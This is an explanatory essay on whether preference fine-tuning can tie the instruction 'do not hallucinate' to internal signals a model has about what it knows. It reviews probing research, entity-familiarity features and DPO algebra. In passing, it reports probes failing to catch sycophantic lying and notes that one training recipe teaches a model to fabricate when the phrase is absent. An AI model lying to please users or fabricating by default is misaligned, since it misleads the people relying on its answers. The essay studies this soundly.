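# Can preference fine-tuning on contrastive examples teach a language model to obey "do not hallucinate"?

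## What does "do not hallucinate" ask of a model?

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software around it picks one. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers set by training. Language models sometimes hallucinate, which means they present as fact a statement that neither the truth nor the supplied text supports. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reports that even frontier models, the most capable of their day, still hallucinate on short factual questions when they cannot consult external tools.

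The simplest way a developer can try to stop a model from hallucinating is to tell it not to. In August 2024, a Reddit user found what appeared to be the system prompts for Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, in the files of a test version of macOS 15.1. A system prompt is text placed before the user's message that tells the model how to behave. Software developer Simon Willison's *macOS 15.1 Beta 1* (2024) reproduces one for mail replies. The model receives a mail, a draft response, and some questions with their answers, and must work the answers into a concise reply of at most 50 words. The prompt ends: "Do not hallucinate. Do not make up factual information."

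Many readers found this funny. A commenter under MacRumors' *Apple's Hidden AI Prompts Discovered in macOS Beta* explained why: "The AI does not know if it's hallucinating or not." The German news site heise online reported similar doubts among experts in *File discoveries allow insight into Apple Intelligence prompts*. Some of the commentators it cites also doubted Apple's instruction to output only valid JSON (a strict data format), but they noted that ordinary software can check the format and ask the model again until it gets it right. Software can also count 50 words, but it has no comparable test for whether a sentence is made up, so "do not hallucinate" can only work through something inside the model.

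### Two kinds of hallucination

A statement can be a hallucination by either of two standards, usually called *factuality* and *faithfulness*, as in *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025). It fails the factuality standard if it is false, whatever text the model was given. It fails the faithfulness standard if the supplied text does not support it, even if it is true.

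*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination benchmark, gives an example in which the standards conflict. A document states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. A user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers "Paris". The answer is factually correct, but it is a hallucination when judged against the document.

The instruction in Apple's mail prompt mostly concerns the supplied text. If the mail, the draft and the answers don't mention a day, a reply that proposes Thursday is making it up, and checking an encyclopedia wouldn't reveal the error. Apple also used a companion prompt, which MacRumors printed too, in which the model picks out the questions in a mail and offers possible answers for the recipient to choose from. The recipient's choice can supply a fact that the model might otherwise invent, and Apple states in the prompt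 that it will help reduce hallucination in the reply.

Bang and colleagues propose judging hallucination against the model's training data rather than against the world. In their example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Games. The answer is false because it is out of date, but they do not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with what the model learned. They do count a description of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist. A signal inside the model might distinguish Storyhouse from bookstores that appeared in training, but it is hard to see how any internal signal could reveal that Paris has since hosted the Games. At best, then, a model without outside sources could obey "do not hallucinate" by holding back what it has not learned, and it would still make some false statements even if it obeyed perfectly.

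### How a model comes to follow instructions

Initial training on large amounts of text teaches a model to continue text, but it needs further training to obey requests. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses. In preference fine-tuning, they show it two responses to a prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and adjust its parameters to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Some methods train on the pairs directly, while others first train a reward model to score responses and then train the language model to earn high scores. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes Apple's use of a reward model. It also reports that human graders disagreed on about 20 to 30 percent of Apple's preference data, usually where the prompt was subjective, difficult or obscure. Models are presumably also most likely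 to fabricate when answering obscure questions, so the preference labels may be least reliable on the prompts where they are most needed.

A contrastive pair consists of two training items that differ in one property, usually two responses to the same prompt. For hallucination, the prompt might be a question about a shop called Storyhouse. The preferred response states that the model has no information about the shop, and the rejected one describes its unique collections of novels. Declining to answer, as in the preferred response, is called abstention.

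### Goldberg's argument

On 9 September 2024 Yoav Goldberg, a researcher in natural language processing, posted a note on GitHub titled *Is telling a model to "not hallucinate" absurd?* On reflection, he saw no reason why the instruction should not work, especially in a model whose preference fine-tuning had included instructions with those words, although his gut reaction had been that it was silly.

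He starts with two conditions that a model must meet to follow any instruction. First, it must be able to perform the task, which means that something in its parameters or mechanisms bears on the objective and can be influenced. Second, it must be able to ground the instruction, by which he means that it associates the words of the request with that mechanism. Grounding in this sense requires only a reliable link between a phrase and a behaviour. One reply to the note denied that the model means or understands anything by the phrase, but this sense of grounding leaves that question aside.

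For hallucination, Goldberg's ability condition is that the model should "know" (his quotation marks) when it hallucinates and/or be able to change its behaviour so that hallucination becomes less likely. The MacRumors commenter's objection concerns knowing, so it would not apply to a model that could lower its rate of fabrication without detecting individual cases.

Goldberg has a suggestion for each route. On knowing, he presumes that retrieving an answer from memory and improvising one are different behaviours that use different internal mechanisms. He cites two studies from 2023 in which researchers read related properties, such as whether a question is unanswerable, from a model's inner layers. He suggests that if an outside observer can read such a signal, the model might be able to use it too after fine-tuning on contrastive examples.

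Goldberg proposes that sharpening the output distribution could reduce hallucination even if the model doesn't know when it is hallucinating. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 and two wrong answers 0.3 and 0.1. If the output is sampled from these probabilities, the model errs 40 percent of the time. Squaring each probability and rescaling them to sum to one gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, which lowers the error rate to about 22 percent, although the model has not detected any errors. Goldberg notes that this helps only if the answer is in the model's parameters. If the most probable answer is wrong, sharpening makes the model give that wrong answer more often.

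He writes that grounding "is easy to achieve with fine-tuning", provided that the ability exists, and concludes that developers can train a model to reduce hallucinations on request. Because the term is so prominent, he guesses that the makers of strong new models have probably done this.

Goldberg's conclusion about what is possible is much better supported than his guess about what companies have done, for which he offers only the popularity of the word. The "easy" step also deserves more suspicion than he gives it, because training on pairs may not attach the phrase to the right signal, even if that signal exists inside the model. If the preferred responses are shorter or more hedged than the rejected ones, the phrase could come to control length or hedging instead. The replies to his note provide little evidence. One user reported "much success" with the instruction, more easily with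 larger models, but gave no measurements. Another worried that the word itself might make a model hallucinate more.

### Less always, or less when told

After training, a model might fabricate less on every prompt, or only when the prompt tells it not to hallucinate. Either outcome could pass for success, but only the second is obedience to the instruction.

The instruction effect measures obedience as the rate of a behaviour without the instruction minus the rate with it, for the same model and questions. An unconditional shift is a change that training produces whether or not the instruction is present. The figures below come from an invented example in which a developer asks a model 100 factual questions, once without "do not hallucinate" and once with it, and counts the fabricated answers. The developer then tries two training recipes, each on a fresh copy of the model.

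| Model | Fabricated, without instruction | Fabricated, with instruction | Instruction effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 38 | 2 points |
| After recipe A | 20 | 19 | 1 point |
| After recipe B | 40 | 19 | 21 points |

With the instruction in place, the models trained with recipes A and B both give 19 fabricated answers. Recipe A has made the model more careful everywhere, so adding the instruction makes almost no difference, while recipe B has taught the model to respond to the instruction. A study that compared only the untrained model without the instruction (40 fabricated answers) and the trained model with it (19) would find a 21-point improvement for both recipes and could not tell them apart.

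For most users recipe A is clearly the better product, and much of the field's progress has been of this kind. Yona and colleagues argue that most gains on factual questions have come from models storing more facts, which lowers the count in both columns. But Goldberg's argument implies that recipe B is possible, so a general fall in hallucination is not evidence for that argument.

His phrase "contrastive examples" doesn't specify how the pairs are built. The Storyhouse pair described above has no instruction in its prompt, and training on pairs like it would tend to teach the model to abstain with or without the instruction. Adding "do not hallucinate" to the prompt of every pair would not obviously help, since no example would show the model what to do when the instruction is missing.

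Even a large instruction effect can mislead when reported on its own. A model that answered "I don't know" to all 100 questions whenever it received the instruction would fabricate nothing but would be useless. As Bang and colleagues point out, abstention prevents hallucinated content without adding knowledge. Reports of the effect therefore need to include the number of correct answers as well as the number of fabricated ones.

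### Why should anyone have to ask?

Goldberg ends by asking why developers who can train a model to hallucinate less on request don't train it to do so always. He thinks the instruction may be absurd in one sense, which is that users have to give it at all. He supposes that always avoiding hallucination might have side effects that model trainers and product managers dislike, and he asks anyone who knows of such effects to tell him.

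Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) gave a partial answer a year later in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, much as exams do for students. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while a blank earns zero. On this account, the default results from how developers score models, and nobody needs to have chosen it after weighing it against side effects.

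Accuracy matters little in some applications. Apple's example is a bakery game, where characters order bagels and a strange flavour might be funny. A developer who uses one model for both that game and a mail program has some reason to want an instruction that controls whether the model makes things up.

### What Apple's case can and cannot show

The macOS files may support Goldberg's guess, since a company would hardly ship an instruction it had found useless, but Willison's post shows why they are hard to interpret. He had assumed that Apple handled tasks like summarization with adapters, which Apple (2024) describes as small collections of weights (parameters) laid over a shared model to specialize it for one feature, without changing the shared parameters. When the prompts turned up, Willison took them as a sign that Apple was using plain prompting instead. He then added a correction,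 noting that developers can tune an adapter to work with one specific prompt, so Apple may have been using both.

If Apple trained the mail adapter with this prompt, every training example would have contained the same instructions, including "Do not hallucinate". The adapter might produce careful replies, but nothing in its training would link that care to those three words rather than to the rest of the prompt or to the adapter being switched on. Deleting the sentence could make the replies worse just because the prompt no longer matched the training data. Apple wrote in its 2024 overview that it had no adapter focused on composition, and the file name of the mail prompt begins with "com.apple.textComposition". This suggests that Apple used prompting alone, though the remark concerned its writing benchmarks and does not establish what the August beta contained.

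Apple's later advice to outside developers relies little on the instruction. *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a talk about building apps on Apple's roughly 3-billion-parameter model, warns developers against relying on the model for facts. Asked for ten popular bagel flavours, the model had described a plain bagel as covered in toppings. The talk advises developers who need facts to consider putting verified information in the prompt, and to check the output thoroughly. It also recommends an all-caps "DO NOT" for stopping unwanted output, and says Apple trained the model to obey a developer's instructions over a user's prompts. So Apple recommends negative commands in general, but recommends other measures against invented facts. In a developer forum thread, *Summarization that must not hallucinate numbers*, an Apple engineer likewise recommended constraining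 the output format and using tools to do the arithmetic.

None of this refutes Goldberg, because a small model with limited knowledge will get facts wrong however well it obeys, and Apple's advice follows from that limit alone. Apple's guidance on adapters is closer to his view, since it lists making the model adhere to a policy as one reason for further training. The 2025 advice also concerned a model that Apple has since replaced. *What's new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026) presents an on-device model "rebuilt from the ground up" and a framework that lets developers quantify accuracy as they change their prompts. A developer could use this framework to run the same questions with and without "Do not hallucinate" and measure the instruction effect.

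## Can a model tell when it is about to fabricate?

If a developer ran that comparison and found no instruction effect, the reason could be that training never linked the phrase to anything inside the model, or that the model contains nothing useful to link it to. The two studies Goldberg cites count against the second explanation only if what the researchers detected is close to fabrication and can affect what the model writes.

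### What a probe measures

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs a list of numbers, its activations, which the next layer takes as input. A probe is a small classifier that takes the activations from one layer and predicts a property of the text, such as whether a sentence is true. To train one, researchers run the model on labelled examples, record the activations at a chosen layer and token, and adjust the classifier to match the labels as closely as possible. The language model itself does not change. The simplest probes are linear: they multiply each activation by a learned weight and add up the results. A high total might mean that the sentence is false.

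Researchers then test the probe on new examples. Many report AUROC, which here is the chance that the probe ranks a random hallucination above a random correct answer. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A good probe score shows that the activations carry information correlated with the label, but that information may not be about truth. If most of the false sentences in a dataset are about obscure towns, a probe that detects obscurity will do well on them and badly on false sentences about Paris. Testing on new topics partly guards against this. A good score also doesn't show that the model uses the information. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

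### The two studies Goldberg cites

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, wrote 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics. For most topics, they made the false sentences by taking a value from the wrong row of a table of facts, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained a probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not rely on facts about one subject. Using activations from the best layer of Facebook's OPT-6.7b, the probe averaged 71 percent accuracy, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. Its accuracy ranged from 61 percent for animals to 81 percent for cities.

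The same kind of classifier was only 54 percent accurate when it used activations from BERT, an older language model, so the wording of the sentences revealed little about whether they were true. When asked directly whether a sentence was true, OPT-6.7b was never more than 52 percent accurate. Showing it a few labelled examples first raised this to about 54 percent. The activations therefore held information that the model's own answers hardly reflected. OPT-6.7b had no instruction tuning, which may explain its poor answers, and Goldberg hopes that fine-tuning would close the gap between the activations and the answers.

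Despite the title, the study measured factuality, not intent to deceive. Most of its evidence came from complete sentences that the researchers supplied, about facts the model had probably seen in training. It is easier for a model to recognize that such a sentence is false than to anticipate that it is about to write a false one. Azaria and Mitchell point out that a model may be unable to avoid an error it can recognize afterwards, because it commits to one token at a time. After "Pluto is the smallest", GPT-4 continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false. The sentence could have ended truthfully, for instance with "of the nine planets that astronomers recognized until 2006", but the most likely continuation was wrong.

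In the other study, *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave three instruction-tuned models a passage and a question that the passage might not answer. They trained linear probes on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions, using last-layer activations from an earlier point than the previous study did, the first token of the response. This tests faithfulness, because the probes were trained to detect whether the passage contains the answer.

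The probes scored between 75.5 and 90.4 on F1, a measure out of 100 that is high only if a classifier finds most of the unanswerable questions and raises few false alarms. Probes on the first layer, which represents words without their context, scored at most 48.4. But the models usually answered the unanswerable questions anyway. On questions from Google users, Flan-T5-xxl scored 5.7 at recognizing the unanswerable ones. When the prompt included instructions for what to do if a question had no answer, the score rose to 85.6.

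The probes scored about the same with either prompt in nearly every case, so the information was already present without the extra sentence, which changed whether the output reflected it. This is probably the best early evidence for Goldberg, although the sentence was more helpful than "do not hallucinate" because it raised the possibility of an unanswerable question and suggested a response. It also lowered scores on answerable questions by about 8 percent on average.

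Slobodkin and colleagues then tested whether a model uses this information. They altered the activations of another model, Flan-UL2, so that no linear probe could recover answerability from them. The model's F1 at recognizing unanswerable questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2. The percentage of answerable questions it answered exactly also fell, from 87.1 to 82.0, so the procedure removed something else too. Still, the output clearly depended on the erased information.

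Apple's mail prompt asks for this sort of faithfulness, and the result is encouraging for that use. It is weaker evidence about questions that a model must answer from memory, because a model can compare a question with a passage in front of it but has no list of what it remembers. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) looked for expressions of uncertainty in the responses of 20 models. The models showed some ability to recognize the limits of their knowledge, but far less than people have.

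### Features for unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a signal of whether a model remembers facts about an entity. They asked two versions of Google's Gemma 2 to complete facts about basketball players, movies, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They dropped the cases in between.

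They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They scored each feature by taking the share of unknown entities on which it was active and subtracting the share of known ones. A score near 1 means that the feature is active on nearly all unknown entities and almost no known ones. To find a feature that worked across all four types of entity, they picked the one whose lowest score across the types was highest. It was active on the made-up player Wilson Brown and on titles like "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". A counterpart for known entities was active on LeBron James, "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". Both features respond at the last token of the name, before the model starts its answer.

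Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown entities. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the model declined to answer nearly all of them. When they changed the model's weights so that it could no longer represent this feature, it declined far less often than usual. Strengthening the feature could also make the model decline a question about a famous player. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B, and the interventions were about twice the size of the model's normal activations. These results show that the feature can control refusal, but not how much it contributes when nobody intervenes.

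The autoencoders learned these features from the base model, whereas Google taught the model to decline questions later, during fine-tuning. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning repurposed an existing mechanism. If so, developers have already attached a behaviour to an internal signal, which is much of what Goldberg describes. But they attached it for every prompt, so this does not show whether a phrase could switch the behaviour on and off.

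The same feature affects how the model looks up facts. When Gemma recalls a fact about a familiar entity, attention heads carry information from the name to the position where the answer begins. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when it was familiar. This supports Goldberg's guess that retrieving an answer and improvising one involve different processes.

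### How familiarity produces a confident invention

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a similar arrangement in the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku by tracing how its features influence one another as it responds. A group of features that they label "can't answer" appears to be active by default whenever a user asks something. Features for familiar entities and known answers suppress this group, which allows the model to reply.

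The model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. The name Michael Batkin doesn't activate familiar-entity features strongly enough to suppress the model's default of declining to answer, so it apologizes and replies that it can find no record of him. When the researchers artificially activated those features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

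The same thing can happen without any interference. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Karpathy's name had activated some of the familiar-entity features, though less strongly than Jordan's, and these features partly suppressed "can't answer". Once the model had started to answer, it had to give a title, and a famous deep learning paper was a plausible choice because Karpathy works on deep learning. When the researchers weakened the familiar-entity features enough, the model declined to answer.

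The made-up answer sounds confident because the model was familiar with Karpathy, but the question required familiarity with his publications. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, the model said it could not confidently name a paper. A model that decides whether to answer by whether it recognizes a name will therefore tend to fabricate about people it knows something about. The definition Ferrando and colleagues used has the same problem, since a model that gets two facts about a film right may know nothing else about it.

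They did find a signal closer to what this case needs. Using questions that the smaller, earlier Gemma 2B had attempted, they looked for features whose activity before the answer began differed between right and wrong answers. The best one had an AUROC of 0.73. It is also active on news reports in which something is undisclosed or still under investigation, so it seems to relate to missing information in general. It is accurate enough to be useful for adding a warning, but a model that declined whenever this feature was active would withhold many correct answers.

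Lindsey and colleagues caution that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published examples are among these successes. They needed strong interventions, and activating the "unknown name" features for Michael Jordan did not produce the expected refusal.

### Recall or truth?

The Karpathy case suggests that a model detects whether it has something to recall. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that this is true of the internal signals in general. Their example of a correct completion is "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago", and their example of a false one is "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago". Both draw on the same strong association between Obama and Chicago, so the activations may look alike. When a model invents a birthplace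 for Brenda Johnston, whom it knows nothing about, it has no such association to use.

To test this, they gave 12,293 factual prompts to LLaMA-3-8B, which completed 3,506 correctly. To sort the errors by how much each depended on the subject of the prompt, they blocked the model's attention from the final position to the subject's name and measured how much the probabilities of the possible next tokens changed. They classed an error as associated if the change exceeded the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. This gave 1,406 associated errors, like the Chicago birthplace, and 7,381 unassociated errors, like Brenda Johnston's.

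| Signal in LLaMA-3-8B | AUROC on associated errors | AUROC on unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activations at the final position | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

All five signals identify unassociated errors well. On associated errors, even the best probe performs poorly, and the model's own probabilities do no better than guessing. Results were similar on a second model, Mistral-7B.

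Part of this pattern comes from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They selected errors that depended heavily on the subject, as correct recall does, and then found that these errors resembled correct recall. They acknowledge this for the attention measurements and offer a check. When they corrupted the activations at the subject's name or at the final position, associated errors again behaved like correct answers, which makes the finding more convincing. Associated and unassociated errors are still probably two ends of a scale, since the researchers chose the cut-off between them.

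On LLaMA's prompts, about 84 percent of the errors were unassociated, so a signal that tracked only recall would be relevant to most of them. But for the most famous subjects, measured by Wikipedia readers, 34 percent of completions were unassociated errors and 14 percent were associated errors, so associated errors made up nearly a third of the mistakes. People probably ask about famous subjects more often than those subjects appear in this dataset, and are less likely to doubt a fluent answer about them.

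Azaria and Mitchell's results leave open the possibility of catching some associated errors after the model has written them, because their probe read whole sentences, whereas Cheang and colleagues read the activations just before an answer. A model that has written that Obama was born in Chicago might hold information that conflicts with the sentence, because it may also have learned that he was born in Honolulu. But Azaria and Mitchell made their false sentences by borrowing values from other rows of a table. Such falsehoods are much less plausible than the one about Obama, and the probe's accuracy was still only moderate.

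### Does the signal carry over to new questions?

Fine-tuning can cover only a small part of what users will ask, so any signal a model learns to use has to work on unfamiliar material. Several 2026 studies have tested this with probes, with mixed results. *TriLens* (2026) trained detectors on each of four benchmarks and tested them on the other three. Azaria and Mitchell's method averaged an AUROC of 0.778 on the benchmark it was trained on and 0.678 on the others. A new method measures how uncertain the model's provisional prediction is at each layer, and its AUROC fell less, from 0.907 to 0.848.

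*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) was less successful. Its probes were trained on two question-answering datasets and tested on a third, and neither the new design nor an ordinary linear probe transferred reliably. The paper suggests that the datasets differed too much in answer format and types of error. *FLaG* (2026) likewise argues that hallucinations have several causes, and that a single boundary between good and bad activations lumps them together. Its detector allows for several types of failure and kept most of its accuracy on new datasets.

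For faithfulness, *Grounding Probes* (2026) found that transfer varied by task. Probes trained on one collection of responses to supplied documents scored between 0.837 and 0.943 on question answering from another collection, but only between 0.643 and 0.704 on summaries, even though the training data included summaries. These probes read the activations of a separate observer model, not the model that wrote the text. The results therefore show that a model can detect unsupported claims in text it did not write, but a model might not have the same signal while generating its own text.

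The most useful result for Goldberg comes from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), which used the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, and those trained on any of five types of truth worked well on the other four, but they failed to detect sycophantic lying, where a model tells users what they want to hear. One probe trained on an unusual form of lying scored about 0.28 on the five types, so it tended to rank true and false statements backwards. But a probe trained on all the types together did well on every one. Poor transfer from a narrow dataset therefore doesn't prove there is no general signal, and a developer who built contrastive pairs from varied material might reach that signal.

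Transfer between models matters much less here, because a model that learns to avoid fabrication only needs to use its own activations. *CHORD* (2026) moved probes between three models of about 8 billion parameters, and accuracy fell to nearly random. That is a problem for building a universal detector.

### What a model could do with the signal

The signal is strongest when the model has nothing to recall, as with Wilson Brown or Brenda Johnston. It is weaker when the model recognizes the subject but lacks the particular fact, and weaker still when a strong association supplies the wrong answer. If the training data repeated a falsehood often enough for the model to learn it as a fact, recalling it should look like any other recall. Bang and colleagues would not call such an answer a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data. But they would presumably count the claim that Obama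 was born in Chicago, so even by their definition a model could have trouble withholding every hallucination.

A model can use the signal without being able to describe it. Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that models can sometimes identify a concept researchers have injected into their activations. Goldberg's argument requires only that the activations influence the output, as they do when Gemma declines a question.

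The most obvious use is abstention. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA to decline 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors, while keeping its answers to 1,000 that it got right. On new questions, it declined 82 percent of those that had led to unassociated errors, 28 percent of those that had led to associated errors, and 29.5 percent of those it had answered correctly. If these rates held for the whole dataset, errors would fall from 8,787 to about 2,340 and correct answers from 3,506 to about 2,470. Associated errors would rise from 16 to 43 percent of all errors. A model trained to decline questions that had produced associated errors declined only 33 percent of new ones.

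Hedging would lose fewer correct answers than refusing, because the model could give its best guess and say it was unsure. But its stated uncertainty would have to reflect its internal signal, and at present the two seem only loosely connected. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature did, however, move its answers about familiar entities towards "no".

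In a longer answer, a model could also leave out facts it doesn't know, but the signal would have to arrive before it began the sentence. Azaria and Mitchell describe a model that writes about Tiztoutine, a town in Morocco, and begins a sentence with "Tiztoutine has a population of". If the model never learned the figure, it can then only guess or break off awkwardly. Cheang and colleagues tested only short factual completions, and the features that Ferrando and colleagues found respond to a name, which might not be enough to identify which facts to omit.

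Goldberg's other suggestion, sampling less randomly, needs no signal, but it would not have helped with any of the errors that Cheang and colleagues collected. They already had the models choose the most probable token at every step, which is the least random option, and LLaMA still got 8,787 prompts wrong. For unassociated errors, the probability was spread over many possible answers, so picking the top one only made the model's guesses consistent. For associated errors, it was concentrated on a few answers, as it was when the model was right.

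## How can training on pairs tie a phrase to a behaviour?

Even if a model has a usable signal that it has nothing to recall, training must still make the words "do not hallucinate" change how the model uses that signal. Goldberg expects fine-tuning on contrastive examples to do this. Whether it does depends on how the developer combines the responses with the instruction, and simple algebra is enough to find which combinations succeed.

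### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model, which makes it the easiest kind of preference fine-tuning to analyse. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a number called the loss. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, defined a loss that treats everything before the response as one prompt. Gallego (2024), in *Configurable Safety Tuning of Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*, wrote the system prompt into it separately. For one training pair, this gives

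L = −log σ(β · m)

m = log [π(y⁺ | s, x) / π₀(y⁺ | s, x)] − log [π(y⁻ | s, x) / π₀(y⁻ | s, x)]

The symbols mean the following:

- s is the instruction, such as a system prompt containing "do not hallucinate", and x is the user's question.
- y⁺ is the chosen (preferred) response and y⁻ is the rejected one.
- π(y | s, x) is the probability that the model in training writes y after s and x. π₀(y | s, x) is the same probability for the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before training.
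- m is the margin, which measures how far training has moved the odds in favour of the chosen response.
- β is a positive number that the developer sets. Larger values keep the model closer to the reference model.
- σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5, and log is the natural logarithm.

Before training, the two models are identical, so m = 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training multiplies the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by nine, then m = log 9, or about 2.2, and with β = 1 the loss falls to about 0.11.

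The formula comes from the older method that uses a reward model, whose score for a response is r. Rafailov and colleagues assume that a rater prefers y⁺ to y⁻ with probability σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)). The language model then has to earn high scores while paying a penalty, proportional to β, for departing from the reference model. For the model that does this best,

r(s, x, y) = β log [π(y | s, x) / π₀(y | s, x)] + β log Z(s, x)

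where Z(s, x) is a normalizing factor that depends on the prompt but not on the response. Subtracting the score of y⁻ from the score of y⁺ cancels the Z terms and leaves β · m.

The loss compares two responses to the same prompt, never one response under two prompts. Because of this cancellation, an instruction can affect the loss only by changing how the two responses compare. If the same response is preferred whatever the instruction, a model can make the loss arbitrarily small without using the instruction.

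To reduce the loss, each training step moves the parameters in the direction

β · w · [∇log π(y⁺ | s, x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | s, x)], where w = σ(−β · m)

Here ∇log π(y | s, x) is the change in the parameters that raises the log-probability of y fastest. The step pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, and the weight w sets how strongly. At the start w is 0.5. With β = 1, it drops to 0.10 once m reaches 2.2, and it would rise to 0.90 if m reached −2.2, so training concentrates on the pairs where the model has made least progress. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weight could make the model degenerate. A larger β makes the weight fall sooner as m grows. At m = 2.2, the weight is 0.45 for β = 0.1 and 0.25 for β = 0.5.

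### A toy model with two parameters

The following model is an invented illustration, and it leaves out nearly everything about a real network. For any question, it gives either an honest answer or a fabricated one. The chance of the honest one is

σ(a + b · z)

where z = 1 if the instruction is in the prompt and z = 0 if it is not. The parameter a applies to every prompt, and b is what the instruction adds. Both start at 0, so the chance is 0.50 either way. After training, a is the unconditional shift and b is the instruction effect, although both are in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) and not in percentage points.

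With β = 1, a step on a pair whose chosen answer is honest adds η · w to a and η · w · z to b. Here η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of each step. If the chosen answer is fabricated, the step subtracts these amounts. A pair without the instruction has z = 0, so it never changes b.

The table gives the results for four ways of building the training data.

| Training data | a | b | Honest with instruction | Honest without | Instruction effect |
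|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in every prompt | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 15 points |
| Honesty preferred with and without it | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 8 points |
| Reversed pairs | −2.2 | 4.4 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 80 points |
| Honesty preferred with it, starting behaviour held without it | 0 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 40 points |

When the instruction is in every training prompt, z is always 1, so each step adds the same amount to a and to b. Once both reach 1.1, the chance of an honest answer is σ(2.2) = 0.90 with the instruction and σ(1.1) = 0.75 without it. The phrase contributes half of the 2.2 only because it is in every prompt. The data don't require this split, since a model with a = 2.2 and b = 0 would ignore the phrase and have the same loss on every training pair. Pairing honest responses with fabricated ones teaches the model to prefer honesty, but does not by itself make that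 preference depend on the instruction.

Adding pairs without the instruction doesn't help if the honest answer wins in those too. Suppose they make up half the data. Every pair now raises a, but only half of them raise b, so a grows at least twice as fast. Its lead widens a little during training because the model makes less progress on the pairs without the instruction, so the loss gives them more weight. When a reaches 1.1, b is about 0.5, and the chance of an honest answer is σ(1.6) = 0.83 with the instruction and σ(1.1) = 0.75 without it. More training makes the model more honest but shrinks this gap, since both chances approach 1. When a reaches 3, the instruction adds only about 3 points. Recipe A in the earlier example, which halved fabrication everywhere, could have used data like this.

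Reversed pairs use the same two responses twice, with the honest answer marked as preferred when the instruction is present and the fabricated one when it is absent. At first the two versions push a equally in opposite directions, so only b changes. A margin of +2.2 with the instruction and −2.2 without it requires a = −2.2 and b = 4.4, which gives the honest answer chances of 0.90 and 0.10. A model that ignored the instruction could never get its average loss on these data below its starting value of log 2.

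The DPO loss keeps falling as the margins widen, so it has no target margin. To limit the margin, a developer can stop training early or use a related loss called IPO. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) gives the IPO loss as (m − 1/(2τ))², where m is the margin, so setting τ to about 0.23 gives a target of 2.2.

Reversed pairs produce the largest instruction effect in the table, but half of it comes from making the default worse. The developer has trained the model to fabricate whenever the phrase is missing, which few people would want in a product. Attaching each preference to an explicit system prompt could avoid this. Gallego's data do so with one prompt for an uncensored assistant and one for a harmless assistant. The equivalent here would be to pair "do not hallucinate" with an opposite instruction, such as "make up whatever you like", which gets its own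 parameter c. The pushes on a then cancel throughout training. The model can reach b = 2.2 and c = −2.2 while a stays at 0, so a prompt with neither instruction still gives 0.50. *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data* (Gallego, 2025) uses the same construction for writing style, with system prompts that specify different levels of a quality.

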